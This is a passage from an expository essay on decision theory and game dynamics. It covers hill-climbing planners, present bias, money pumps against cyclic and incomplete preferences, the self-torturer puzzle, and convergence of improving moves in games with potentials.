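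In the three-state example, a search from A reaches B, which is worse, then continues one more move and reaches C. The café owner would find the restaurant in the same way, without having to decide in advance how far to look.

Enforced hill-climbing needs only the ordering of the states, so it ignores how bad the intermediate states are. It would go from a state with value 5 to one with value 6 through −100 as readily as from 5 to 9 through 2. This isn't a problem for FF, because it searches for a plan before anyone carries it out and its only aim is to reach a goal.

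The planner FF ranks states by an estimate of how many moves away the goal is, rather than by preferences. It gets this estimate by solving an easier version of the problem, in which a move never makes a true condition false. The estimate is a rough value function, since it depends on what the program can still reach.

Enforced hill-climbing can fail if it enters a dead end, a state from which no sequence of moves leads to the goal. For the couple who wanted a workshop, the garage is a dead end, and the method would lead them to build it because it is the nearest improvement.

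Hoffmann and Nebel prove that enforced hill-climbing always reaches the goal if the problem has no dead ends. The search fails only if it has examined every state it can reach and found none with a better score. Without dead ends, it can always reach a goal state, which has the best possible score, so it never fails. By the same argument, an agent that ranks finitely many states by preference always reaches its top-ranked state by enforced hill-climbing if it can reverse every move. But finding out whether a problem has dead ends is PSPACE-complete.

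FF tries enforced hill-climbing first, without checking in advance whether it will work. If it fails, it usually fails quickly, and FF starts again with a slower search that can abandon early moves. This happened in the competition on some tasks from the card game Freecell, when FF reached positions where it couldn't move any card. With the slower search, it solved four of the five full-sized games, and no other program solved any of them. Hoffmann and Nebel also tried random restarts, which didn't help because every attempt ran into the same kind of trouble.

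The time needed to search outward grows exponentially with the distance to a better state, so the method is fast only when that distance is short. In the competition's Logistics tasks, which involve delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, a better state was usually one move away and very rarely as many as three, regardless of the task's size.

Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, studied thirty standard kinds of planning problem to see how common this is. He assumed that the program could find the shortest solution to the easier version of each problem, which is itself NP-hard. Under that assumption, in twelve of the thirty kinds, the distance to a better state has a limit that doesn't grow with the size of the task, and the score reveals every dead end. Enforced hill-climbing needs only polynomial time on these twelve, not counting the time to calculate the score.

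These results make Bylander's look less discouraging, but they come from test problems that researchers chose, and Hoffmann and Nebel say they designed FF partly by watching how it did on some of them. They also report that in almost all the existing test problems it is easy, at least in principle, to find a plan, though not necessarily the shortest one. Nobody has shown that the decisions people face are as easy.

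### Planning a detour and then abandoning it

A planner may give up on a detour halfway. This can be sensible if it learns something new, such as that C is no longer available. But people also abandon plans when nothing has changed except that time has passed.

That can't happen to a planner with a constant discount factor, apart from ties. It gives each period δ times the weight of the period before, so if the detour was the best plan in A, going on to C is still the best plan in B. An agent with present bias gives extra weight to the present. In the usual model, it multiplies the weight of every later period by a further factor β < 1, so the weights are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. A loss that looked acceptable in advance can then become unacceptable when it arrives.

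Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, give an example in which costs are attached to moves instead of states. A task has two stages, which cost 1 and 4, and completing both brings a reward of 7. The agent has a β of 1/2 and doesn't otherwise discount the future. At the start, the whole task seems to cost 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 and the reward seems worth 3.5, so the agent begins. After the first stage, the remaining cost is 4 and the reward still seems worth 3.5, so the agent quits, having incurred a cost of 1 without getting the reward.

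If the stage that takes 4 units of effort came first, the task would seem to take 4.5 and the agent would never start. Detours whose hardest part comes late are the ones a present-biased agent is most likely to start and then abandon.

An agent can also change its route. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, three routes lead to the agent's goal, with total costs of 20, 24 and 26. The lowest-cost route begins with a step that costs 16, so the agent starts on the second route. Partway along, it switches to the third, bringing its total cost to 26, because the next step there costs 2 instead of 8.

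Both examples involve naive agents, which don't foresee that their rankings will change. An agent that foresaw this could use backward induction on its own future choices. In the first example, it would see that it was going to quit after the first stage, so it wouldn't start.

Abandoning a detour can leave an agent worse off than one that never plans. Suppose A is worth 5 and C is worth 9, and that between them lie two states, B₁, worth 4, and B₂, worth 0. The agent can reverse every move, and it gets the utility of a new state as soon as it moves there. Let δ be 0.9 and β be 0.4. Its options then look like this:

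| Present state | Go on now | Go on next period | Stay in A or go back there for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.2 | 32.7 | 23 |
| B₁ | 32.4 | 33.2 | 23 |

The agent leaves A for B₁ at once, planning to continue to B₂ and then C. Once in B₁, it decides to wait until the next period to move to B₂. It makes the same decision every period, so it stays in B₁ forever. A greedy agent would have stayed in A, which is better than B₁.

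Economists call this kind of repeated delay procrastination. Kleinberg and Oren take their main example from George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a package, each day meaning to send it the next. Suppose sending it costs c and each day's delay costs x. An agent that multiplies present costs by 1/β puts the task off if (1/β − 1)c is more than x. With a β of 1/2, it will put off a task that costs 10 even if each day of delay costs 3. Kleinberg and Oren prove that, roughly speaking, present bias can make a task cost vastly more than necessary only if the task contains a long series of such chances to delay.

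Taking options away can help a present-biased agent, as a deadline often does. The agent in B₁ would go on to C if it could neither stay in B₁ nor return to A. A planner with a constant discount factor never benefits from fewer options. It can be hard to work out which options to remove for a present-biased agent. According to *Time-inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find* (2019), finding a set of options that will keep such an agent going until it reaches its goal is NP-complete in general.

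## Cyclic and incomplete preferences

A present-biased agent gets into trouble because its ranking changes over time, but an agent with fixed preferences can get into similar trouble if those preferences are cyclic, for example if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose a man compares three used cars on comfort, running costs and looks, and prefers whichever car wins on two of the three.

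| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | C | B | A |
| Running costs | B | A | C |
| Looks | A | C | B |

Someone might prefer option B to A for its comfort and running costs, C to B for its comfort and looks, and A to C for its running costs and looks. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gives a version with a hundred options and a hundred criteria. Each option after the first beats the one before it on 99 criteria, and the first beats the last on 99.

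With an ordinary preference ordering, a greedy agent never returns to a state it has left, but the proof depends on transitivity. Suppose a man prefers car B to car A, C to B, and A to C. If he can always exchange his car for the one he prefers at no cost, he will go on exchanging cars forever. He also can't use the Bellman equation, because it requires utilities and no three numbers satisfy u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A).

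### The trader's three calls

Suppose the man prefers each car to the one before it by more than a dollar, and paying a few dollars doesn't change this. He owns A. Three times, a trader offers him only the next car in the cycle, in exchange for his current car and one dollar. If he is greedy, he accepts every time, because each trade takes him to a state he strictly prefers. He ends up with A again and three dollars less. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and many think it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

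In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist objects that the pump works because the man can't plan, not because his preferences are cyclic. If he could go round the cycle and get his money back, he would be in the state he started from. The pump works only because money doesn't appear from nowhere, a fact about the world that a planner can take into account. A greedy agent can't, but it also does badly with an ordinary ordering, as when it stays in A forever in the three-state example.

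The objection succeeds if the trader goes away for good after one refusal. Rabinowicz shows this by backward induction. At the last call, the man would trade C for A, since he prefers A with three dollars less to C with two dollars less. So at the second call, he is choosing between B with one dollar less and A with three dollars less, and he keeps B. At the first call, he expects to end with B for a dollar, which he prefers to A, so he trades once and then stops. However long the cycle, an agent with foresight does at least as well against such a trader as it would by refusing the first offer, because it correctly predicts where accepting will lead.

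### A trader who keeps coming back

Rabinowicz then changes one detail. If the man refuses an offer, the trader repeats it at the next call. There are still only three calls, and the number of trades determines the result:

| Trades | Car at the end | Dollars paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | C | 2 |
| 3 | A | 3 |

At the third and last call, the man trades whichever car he has, because the next one is worth over a dollar more to him and no further offers will come. At the second call, he knows that he will trade at the third. If he has already traded once, he will make three trades in total if he accepts and two if he refuses, and he prefers three. If he hasn't traded yet, he will make two trades if he accepts and one if he refuses, and he prefers two. At the first call, he therefore expects three trades if he accepts and two if he refuses, so he accepts. He ends with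 A and three dollars less, just like the greedy agent.

The man accepts every offer because refusing one reduces the total number of trades by one, and he always prefers one more trade to one fewer. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with any number of calls and a cycle of any length. With two calls, the man ends with C and two dollars less, although he would rather have kept A even if C had been free.

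To check that the cycle causes the loss, suppose the man prefers C to both other cars and still prefers B to A. If he uses backward induction against the same trader, he buys C for two dollars, the best of the four results, and refuses to trade again. He plans as before, but without the cycle he no longer loses money. So nostalgebraist's diagnosis is wrong for this trader.

The man could instead compare whole plans at the start. He prefers one trade to none, two to one, three to two, and none to three, so no plan is best. He can sensibly rule out three trades, because he prefers that result only to the result of two trades, and he prefers keeping A for nothing to both. But his preferences among the other three results still form a cycle.

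Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still judge some of the options worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if it can't. The man might consider the three cars equally good choices, since each wins on one criterion. Even then, he may still trade all the way around the cycle. If he plans to trade twice and keep C, at the third call he can only keep C or go on to A, and he prefers to go on.

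In a footnote, nostalgebraist allows that a cycle may make planning impossible to define, and that this may be the real reason to avoid cycles. The example partly supports this. The man can still choose what to do by backward induction, which only requires comparing two results at a time, but he can't find the best plan because none exists.

### A trader who asks for money first

Backward induction relies on the disputed assumption that the agent will choose rationally later even if it has already chosen irrationally. According to backward induction, the man should accept the trader's first offer. If he refuses, he has made a mistake by that standard and may have reason to expect more mistakes, in which case refusing could be the better choice.

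Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, respond to this problem with a new pump. (In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), Rabinowicz had already described another decision problem in which foresight leads an agent with cyclic preferences to defeat itself.) Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, makes the new pump the basis of a general defence. Applied to the cars, it has a trader make up to three offers and leave as soon as the man accepts one:

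1. Pay a dollar and keep A.
2. Exchange A for C at no cost.
3. Exchange A for B at no cost.

If the man reached the last offer, he would take B. Knowing this, he would take C at the second offer, since he prefers C to B. At the first offer, he is therefore choosing between C and A with a dollar less, so he pays the dollar. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson's proof that the man should pay doesn't assume that he stays rational after a mistake. Suppose he could reach the last offer without making a mistake. He would then take B. But he would have foreseen this at the second offer and should have taken C, so refusing C was a mistake. Now suppose he could reach the second offer without making a mistake. He would take C, but he should have foreseen that too, and paid to keep A. So refusing to pay is a mistake. In a longer version, a man whose preferences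 aren't sensitive to small sums pays more than a million dollars.

Few people meet such a trader, but Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on their situation. Gustafsson also agrees that paying is the right choice given the man's preferences, but he blames the preferences because they prevent the man from keeping A for free.

Others object that money-pump arguments would also condemn ordinary preferences, because some pumps work on people who have them. Suppose a trader makes an agent an infinite series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money. The agent may stop at any time and keep what it has received, but if it accepts every offer, it must return it all and pay a fee. A greedy agent that prefers more money to less accepts every offer and ends up paying. Gustafsson replies that foresight can't require accepting every offer,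 because an agent that expected to accept all the later ones would refuse the first. He only sketches an answer to the harder question of when the agent should stop.

### Does losing money prove irrationality?

Rabinowicz invented a money pump that works even against agents with foresight, but he denies that it proves cyclic preferences irrational. He thinks we should also ask whether an agent has good grounds for its preferences, and he compares such preferences to beliefs that a bookmaker can exploit.

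Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1/5 chance that propaganda will lower her confidence in some claim to 1/2. She also thinks that if this happens, the claim will still have a 3/4 chance of being true. A bookmaker sells her two bets that seem fair to her. The first costs 1 unit of money and pays 5 if her confidence falls. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, but is refunded if her confidence doesn't fall. If her confidence does fall, he buys the second bet back for 10, which now seems fair to her. She then gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. If her confidence doesn't fall, she loses 1 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second. She loses 1 unit either way, even though her distrust of her future beliefs may be reasonable.

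Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the car owner doesn't expect his judgement to get worse. He therefore adds an example about a couple who own things jointly but make decisions separately. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, while the husband prefers C to B. A trader can sell B to the wife, then C to the husband, then A back to the wife, charging each time. The couple lose three dollars although neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks that a person at different times can be like this couple. Each decision can be rational even if the decisions don't fit together, though it would be good if they did.

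The couple's example shows that a series of rational choices can lose money, but it doesn't show that the car owner's preferences are rational. The couple lose money because they disagree, whereas the car owner loses money despite having the same preferences at every call. Gustafsson's argument is stronger here, if one accepts that rational preferences must never force an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

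### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's answer to money pumps is resolute choice. A resolute agent compares all the plans at the start, adopts one with an acceptable result, and carries it out even when it would otherwise choose differently. The car owner could decide to refuse all three offers in Gustafsson's pump and keep A without paying anything. This works only if the cycle is benign, because in a vicious cycle he would have no acceptable plan to adopt.

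In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) explains how an earlier decision might give someone a reason to act against a later preference. Ulysses, here an office worker on his way home, wants to have dinner with his wife but expects to change his mind when his friends call to him from a bar. On Elster's view, he has to remove the temptation, perhaps by taking another route. Verbeek thinks deciding in advance can be enough, because Ulysses has reason to distrust the judgement he will make outside the bar. The car owner has no such reason, because his preference between C and A is the same at the last call as when he made his plan.

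Gustafsson considers six accounts of how a resolute agent keeps to its plan, and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments:

| How the agent keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its present preferences | This is irrational if those preferences include everything it cares about |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to give up its old preferences to avoid exploitation, they were irrational |
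| It becomes unable to deviate | People can still deviate after adopting a plan, and removing that ability would be a further option that the original problem doesn't offer |
| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast | This should already count among its ordinary preferences |
| It cares about how it reached a result, as well as the result | Past decisions and lost opportunities are sunk costs |
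| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This doesn't help with a cycle, because it does prefer to deviate |

The objection to changing one's preferences is hard to answer. A man who decides to stop preferring B to A is safe from the trader, but only because his preferences are no longer cyclic. The objection to acting against one's preferences is less decisive. A resolute man can say that his policy leaves him with A and all his money, while backward induction costs him a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that it no longer counts when the man could take a car he prefers. The disagreement is about whether an agent should judge each choice separately or the policy that produces all of them.

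Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He regards resoluteness as a useful ability but not a requirement of rationality. In his view, people have it to different degrees, and usually more for short periods than for long ones. He suggests that an agent should consider only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them. More resolute agents then have more plans to choose from.

### The self-torturer

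In money pumps, another person takes advantage of the cycle. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) describes a case in which small improvements alone lead to a bad result. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a blog post about the case, gives the device settings numbered 0 to 1,000. Once a week, the man can compare the settings and then move up by one. He gets $10,000 for each move, but he can never go back down.

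The self-torturer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings on his pain device, so he always prefers the next one, which pays him another $10,000. But at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all $10 million to return to 0. A greedy agent moves up every week until it reaches 1,000. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, points out that this isn't a money pump, because the man can't buy back a setting he has left.

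Backward induction doesn't give a satisfactory answer either. If the man has exactly 1,000 weeks and can move up in any of them, skipping a week only means he ends at 999 instead of 1,000. He prefers 1,000 to 999, so he never skips.

Suppose instead that a decision to stop is final and, for simplicity, that he prefers the lower of two settings if they are at least 150 apart and the higher one otherwise. At 850, he would rather stop than end at 1,000. At 700, he would expect to end at 850 if he continued, so he would rather stop. The same reasoning gives stopping points at 550, 400, 250 and 100, so if he starts at 0, he stops at 100. If the device had 50 more settings, he would never leave 0, so where he stops depends on settings he will never use.

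Those who think rational preferences must be transitive say that the man got at least one comparison wrong. If he could put a dollar value on avoiding the pain at each setting, the value for setting 1,000 would be more than $10 million. The thousand steps would then add an average of more than $10,000 worth of pain each, so at least one wouldn't be worth taking. But this argument assumes that a single scale can measure both pain and money, and the man's preferences don't fit any such scale.

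Another reply is that the self-torturer can distinguish neighbouring settings indirectly. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She can tell the one-lump and two-lump cups apart by comparing each with the three-lump cup. Similarly, he might find that setting 300 feels different from 0 while 299 doesn't. He could then detect a difference between 299 and 300, but this doesn't settle how much the difference should matter to him.

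Quinn accepts that the man's preferences go in a circle and concludes that the man should be resolute. There is no best place to stop, because for every setting there is another that he prefers. He should therefore choose a reasonable place and stop there, even though he will prefer the next setting. If he correctly foresaw this temptation, it gives him no new reason to abandon his plan.

MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, argues that it isn't irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose by them. On this view, a man who really has such preferences should go all the way to 1,000, since at every earlier setting he would be worse off staying than moving. Andreou disagrees with this reasoning, but notes that the cycle makes it wrong to say simply that 1,000 ranks far below 0.

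Andreou also distinguishes between comparing two options and appraising one by itself. The man might find a setting terrible without comparing it with its neighbour. Such appraisals would give him a reason to stop before the pain becomes terrible, even though none of his pairwise preferences does. He would still have to decide where "terrible" begins, but a rough boundary is enough if he stops well below it.

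### Preferences with gaps

Preferences can also be incomplete without being cyclic. Suppose a teacher can't decide whether her present job, A, is better or worse than a job on a research ship, B. She prefers A to A-minus, which is the same job with $100 a year less. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would therefore prefer B to A-minus. But she has no preference between B and A-minus either, so she isn't indifferent between A and B. Gustafsson treats this insensitivity to small changes as the mark of a gap in someone's preferences.

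Suppose she can move from A to B and from B to A-minus, but can't return to A once she leaves. If she moves only to jobs she strictly prefers, she stays in A. If she rejects only jobs she likes less than her current one, she can move from A to B and then to A-minus, where she does the same work as in A for less money.

Sideways moves on a plateau never leave an agent worse off than when it started, because states tied with the same state are also tied with each other. But two states can each be separated by a gap from the same third state even when the agent prefers one of the two to the other, so sideways moves across gaps can leave it worse off.

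But an agent that refuses every sideways move can miss an improvement, just as it can on a plateau. For example, the job available after B might be A-plus, which is A with a higher salary.

| Rule | If B leads to A-minus | If B leads to A-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Make only strictly preferred moves | stays in A | stays in A |
| Accept any move not dispreferred | may end in A-minus | may end in A-plus |
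| Compare the final states of plans | stays in A or stops in B | goes to A-plus or stops in B |

A planner that compares final states rejects any plan whose final state it ranks below that of another available plan, so it never plans to end in A-minus. But if the teacher moves to B and then makes a new plan, A is no longer available, and she may go on to A-minus.

Gustafsson argues that she shouldn't leave A if A-minus is the next offer. Going to B can't lead to anything she prefers to A, and it could lead to something worse. He uses this precaution to construct a pump in which a rational agent with gaps has to pay. The teacher has A, small payments don't close the gap between A and B, and a trader makes up to four offers, leaving when she accepts one:

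1. Pay one dollar and keep A.
2. Pay two dollars and keep A.
3. Take B.
4. Take B and pay one dollar.

At the last offer, either answer is permissible. At the third, she should therefore take B, because if she refuses, she could end up with B and a dollar less. At the second, it is permissible either to pay two dollars for A or to refuse and expect to take B at the third. At the first, she should pay one dollar, because refusing can't lead to an outcome she prefers to that one and might lead to her paying two.

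### Remembering options already given up

The teacher can avoid both the drift and the pump by remembering her past options and never accepting anything she likes less than one she has already left or refused. If she moves from A to B, she then refuses A-minus, because she gave up A. In the pump with four offers, if she refuses to pay one dollar, she will also refuse to pay two, and if she refuses B, she won't pay for it later. She ends with A or B and pays nothing. If she knows in advance that she will follow the rule, she has no reason to pay at the first offer.

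If she also takes every strict improvement that the rule allows, and her strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes her turn down an improvement. Suppose she has X, and the rule forbids her to take a better option, Y, because she gave up a still better one, Z. By transitivity, Z is better than X. If she gave up Z before she got X, the rule would have stopped her from taking X. If Z became available later, she would have taken it, unless the rule forbade that too because of an even better option given up earlier. Repeating the argument leads to a contradiction after finitely many steps.

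With cyclic preferences, the same rule does conflict with what the agent wants. When the trader keeps coming back, the car owner buys B and then refuses C, even though he prefers C to B, because he has given up A and prefers A to C. By refusing, he pays only one dollar and keeps a car he prefers to his old one.

Gustafsson objects that an option that is no longer available is a sunk cost, so once A is gone, nothing makes it irrational to exchange B for A-minus. But the teacher only needs to be allowed to refuse A-minus, and she is, because she doesn't prefer it to B. Gustafsson would answer that his precaution applies even if she is certain that she will refuse, because what she may rationally do now doesn't depend on what she will do later. This is the weakest step in his argument against gaps, because if she can reliably predict that she won't take A-minus, the possibility of taking it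 is no reason for her to avoid B.

One drawback of the rule is that it makes the teacher's behaviour depend on her past as well as her present state and preferences. Someone who came to the ship from another career might accept A-minus, while a teacher with the same preferences who gave up A would refuse it. To predict what either will do, an observer has to know which options they have given up.

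The rule can also prevent a useful detour. Suppose the teacher can get from B to A-minus, and from there to A-plus. She stays in B if she applies the rule to every move, but she can pass through A-minus to reach A-plus if she applies it only to the final states of her plans.

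## Several agents each improving their own position

An agent with cyclic preferences can prefer every move it makes and still end up where it began. A group can also return to its starting point, even when each member has an ordinary preference ordering, as the couple did when they traded from A to B to C and back to A.

For a group, a state is a combination of strategies, one for each player. An available move is a change of strategy by one player while the others keep theirs. In better-response dynamics, one player at a time makes a move he strictly prefers, until nobody has such a move. In best-response dynamics, the player who moves must also choose the best strategy against the others' current strategies, which is steepest ascent for one player. Both processes stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, the group's counterpart of a local optimum, where no player gains by changing strategy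 alone.

In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each lay a coin on the table. Anna wins if the coins show the same side, and Ben wins if they differ.

| Anna's coin | Ben's coin | Who wants to change |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | Ben |
| heads | tails | Anna |
| tails | tails | Ben |
| tails | heads | Anna |

Each change leads to the next row, and the last one leads back to the first. Neither player's preferences are cyclic. Anna ranks the two matching states above the other two, and Ben ranks them below. A single greedy agent's moves all go up the same ordering, but here every move that goes up one player's ordering goes down the other's. The game has no pure equilibrium, so the players never stop. (It has an equilibrium in which both toss their coins, but tossing a coin is not a definite strategy.)

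### Improvements that leave everyone worse off

Improving moves can also end with every player worse off than before. Suppose two cafés on the same street each earn 3 a month. If only one advertises, it takes the other's customers and earns 5, while the other earns 0. If both advertise, they share the customers again but pay for the advertising, so each earns 1.

| | Second café doesn't advertise | Second café advertises |
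|---|---|---|
| First café doesn't advertise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First café advertises | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither café advertises at first, the first café gains 2 by starting to advertise, and the second then gains 1 by doing the same. Each move helps the café that makes it, yet both cafés end with 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

Both owners would like to go back to not advertising, but no single move leads there. If the first café stops advertising, its payoff drops from 1 to 0, and the second café would then have to stop too, lowering its own payoff from 5 to 3. The tenant who slept on a friend's sofa could count on wanting to take the last step of her detour, but here the last step is up to the second owner, who prefers not to take it.

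### When every improving path ends

The cafés stop after at most two moves, while Anna and Ben go on forever. The difference is that the cafés' game has a potential, a single number attached to each state that rises with every improving move by any player. The number of cafés that advertise is one such potential.

In a game with finitely many states, every improving path ends if and only if the game has a potential. Milchtaich (2026) gives a short proof in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* and credits the theorem to earlier work by Monderer and Shapley and by Kukushkin.

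Suppose first that a potential exists. Every improving move raises it, so every path must end, just as a single greedy agent's does.

Now suppose that every improving path ends. Then no path can lead back to its starting point, because the players could follow it again and again. For each state s, let ℓ(s) be the number of moves in the longest improving path that starts there, and define

P(s) = −ℓ(s).

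If an improving move leads from s to t, players in s can make that move and then follow the longest path from t. So ℓ(s) is at least ℓ(t) + 1, which means P(t) is greater than P(s). P is therefore a potential.

For the cafés, the potential P is −2 if neither advertises, −1 if one does, and 0 if both do. P is highest when both advertise, even though both cafés prefer the state they started in. A potential shows which way the players will move, but it doesn't necessarily measure how well off they are.

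A group of agents with a potential function moves like a single greedy agent that ranks states by that function. The group can therefore stop at a poor local optimum or take exponentially long to stop.

Congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973, are a large family of games with potentials. In these games, the cost of using something depends only on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers each choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The bridge takes each driver 10 minutes if one driver uses it, 20 if two do and 30 if all three do. The tunnel always takes 25 minutes. The potential is the sum, over both routes, of the times for one driver, two drivers and so on, up to the number using that route. With two drivers on the bridge and one in the tunnel, the potential is (10 + 20) + 25 = 55.

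| Drivers on the bridge | Minutes by bridge | Minutes by tunnel | All three drivers' minutes | Rosenthal's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 65 | 55 |
| 3 | 30 | | 90 | 60 |

When a driver leaves a route, the sum loses the last term for that route, which is the time he was taking. When he joins the other route, the sum gains the time he will take there. The sum therefore falls by the number of minutes he saves, so its negative is a potential. Wherever the drivers start, they end up with two on the bridge, which gives the lowest sum. The total time would be lowest with only one on the bridge, but then a driver in the tunnel could save 5 minutes by switching, adding 10 minutes to the trip of the driver already on the bridge.

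### Games with a way out

In a weakly acyclic game, from every state, at least one improving path leads to a pure equilibrium. Many of these games have no potential because some of their other improving paths form cycles. Whether the players follow a path to equilibrium depends on who moves and which improvement they choose.

*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) includes a version of matching pennies with a third option, which we can call stopping. Anna's payoff is listed first.

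| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails | Ben: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: heads | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Anna: tails | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Anna: stop | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose Anna shows heads and Ben shows tails. Anna has 0, and could get 2 by turning her coin or 1 by stopping. If she always takes the best response, she turns her coin, and the two repeat the earlier cycle forever. If she stops instead, Ben can raise his payoff from 0 to 3 by stopping too, which brings them to the only pure equilibrium. The shop assistant made the same kind of choice as turning the coin when she became a supervisor instead of an electrician, and so lost her route to the top.

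If the next move is equally likely to be any of the available improvements, Anna stops half the time. Ben then joins her half the time, since Anna may instead go back to her coin. The players therefore have a 1/4 chance of reaching the equilibrium each round, and the chance that they haven't reached it after twenty rounds is about 0.3%.

The same argument works for any weakly acyclic game with finitely many states, if every improving move always has at least some fixed positive chance of being the next one. From every state, the players then have some chance of following a path to an equilibrium, so they eventually reach one with probability 1.

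Milchtaich shows that weakly acyclic games have a weaker kind of potential. Its value at each state is the negative of the number of moves in the shortest improving path to an equilibrium. From every state except an equilibrium, at least one improving move raises this value, though others may lower it. For example, when Anna shows heads and Ben shows tails, they are two moves from the equilibrium, but Anna's best response takes them to a state five moves away. The weak potential resembles a value function, but players who look only at their own payoffs have no reason to prefer the moves that raise it.

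Checking whether a game is weakly acyclic can be very hard. Fabrikant and colleagues report that the problem is PSPACE-complete, like general planning, even for games with short descriptions. They prove, however, that a game is weakly acyclic if it has exactly one pure equilibrium and still has exactly one whenever strategies are removed, as long as each player keeps at least one strategy. Best responses are then enough to reach the equilibrium from any state. If removing strategies can leave several equilibria instead of one, the guarantee fails for some games with three or more players.

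### Changing only what matters

Sometimes a cycle depends on changes that make no difference to the player who makes them. Suppose a man owns two shops, and a customer visits one of them. The owner's strategy is a high or low price for each shop. He prefers to charge the customer a high price, and she prefers to pay a low one.

A customer is in the first of an owner's two shops, where the price is high. The price in the second is low, so she goes there. The owner then raises the price in the second shop and cuts it in the first, which costs him nothing because the first is empty. The customer goes back to the first shop, and the owner swaps the prices again. This cycle never ends, even though both always make best responses.

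If the owner may change only the price the customer is going to pay, he raises the price in the second shop and leaves the first alone. Both prices are then high, so the customer has no reason to move.

This game belongs to a class in which players move in turn along the branches of a tree and see all earlier moves. Milchtaich gives an abstract example with the same cycle and explains that all finite games in this class are weakly acyclic. In *A Semi-Potential for Finite and Infinite Games in Extensive Form*, Le Roux and Pauly (2019) show that if players change only the choices that lie on the new course of play, this process always ends at an equilibrium, after a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the game's size. Under this restriction, a player can still bring about any outcome she could have brought about without it.

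Le Roux and Pauly also consider players with cyclic preferences. These players may keep changing strategy forever, but under this restriction every player whose preferences aren't cyclic eventually stops. In most games, one player who keeps changing strategy can keep all the others changing theirs.

### The order of moves

The order in which players move can matter as much as which improvements they choose. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a three-player game. The following game works similarly.

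Anna likes to be in the same café as Ben, but Ben avoids her. Their friend Clara lives in another town and wants to visit only when the two are together. While Clara is visiting, Ben is happy to sit with Anna. If Anna and Ben are together and Clara is visiting, nobody wants to change anything.

Suppose Anna and Ben start in the same café, with Clara at home, and the three take turns in the order Anna, Ben, Clara. Anna stays where she is, Ben leaves for the other café, and Clara finds them apart and stays at home. Anna then follows Ben, he leaves again, and Clara again finds them apart, so the cycle repeats forever. If Clara's turn came before Ben's, she would visit at once and everyone would stay. If the order is random, whenever Anna and Ben are together and Clara is at home, the next person to change is equally likely to be Ben or Clara, so Clara soon visits.

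In a game with a potential, the order in which players move can affect which equilibrium they reach and how soon, but they will reach one as long as everyone who wants to move eventually gets a turn. Heinrich and colleagues cite a result that taking turns in rotation is the fastest order on average in such games. In other games, rotation can prevent play from settling.

### How many games have an equilibrium

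Researchers often draw games at random to study how common these properties are. The players' preferences are usually unrelated, and the games are usually generic, meaning that no player is indifferent between two of her strategies when the others keep theirs.

In a random game where n players have two strategies each, a given state is an equilibrium with probability (1/2)ⁿ, because every player must prefer her present strategy to her other one. There are 2ⁿ states, so the game has one equilibrium on average, whatever n is. A single agent who randomly ranks the combinations of ten yes/no features has about 93 local optima on average, so a given state is much more likely to be stable for her than for ten players with unrelated preferences.

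Random games with more strategies also have one equilibrium on average, though some have several and others have none. Heinrich and colleagues report that about 63% of large random games have at least one. In the other 37%, the players never stop switching strategies, whatever order they move in.

These figures change if the players' interests are related. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, compare several kinds of two-player game. For two players with ten strategies each, their formulas give:

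| The players' payoffs | Average number of pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| identical | 5.3 |
| unrelated | 1 |
| exactly opposed | 0.0001 |

Players with identical payoffs can't cycle, because their shared payoff serves as a potential that rises with each improvement. Players almost always cycle when their payoffs are exactly opposed, as in matching pennies.

### Acyclic and connected games

A game is acyclic if no sequence of best responses leads back to its start. Acyclic games are extremely rare among large random games. If two players have two strategies each and all other players keep their strategies fixed, the pair's four states form a square with four possible moves between them. Each move is equally likely to be an improvement in either direction. Two of the 16 combinations of directions form cycles, so the square contains a copy of matching pennies with probability 1/8.

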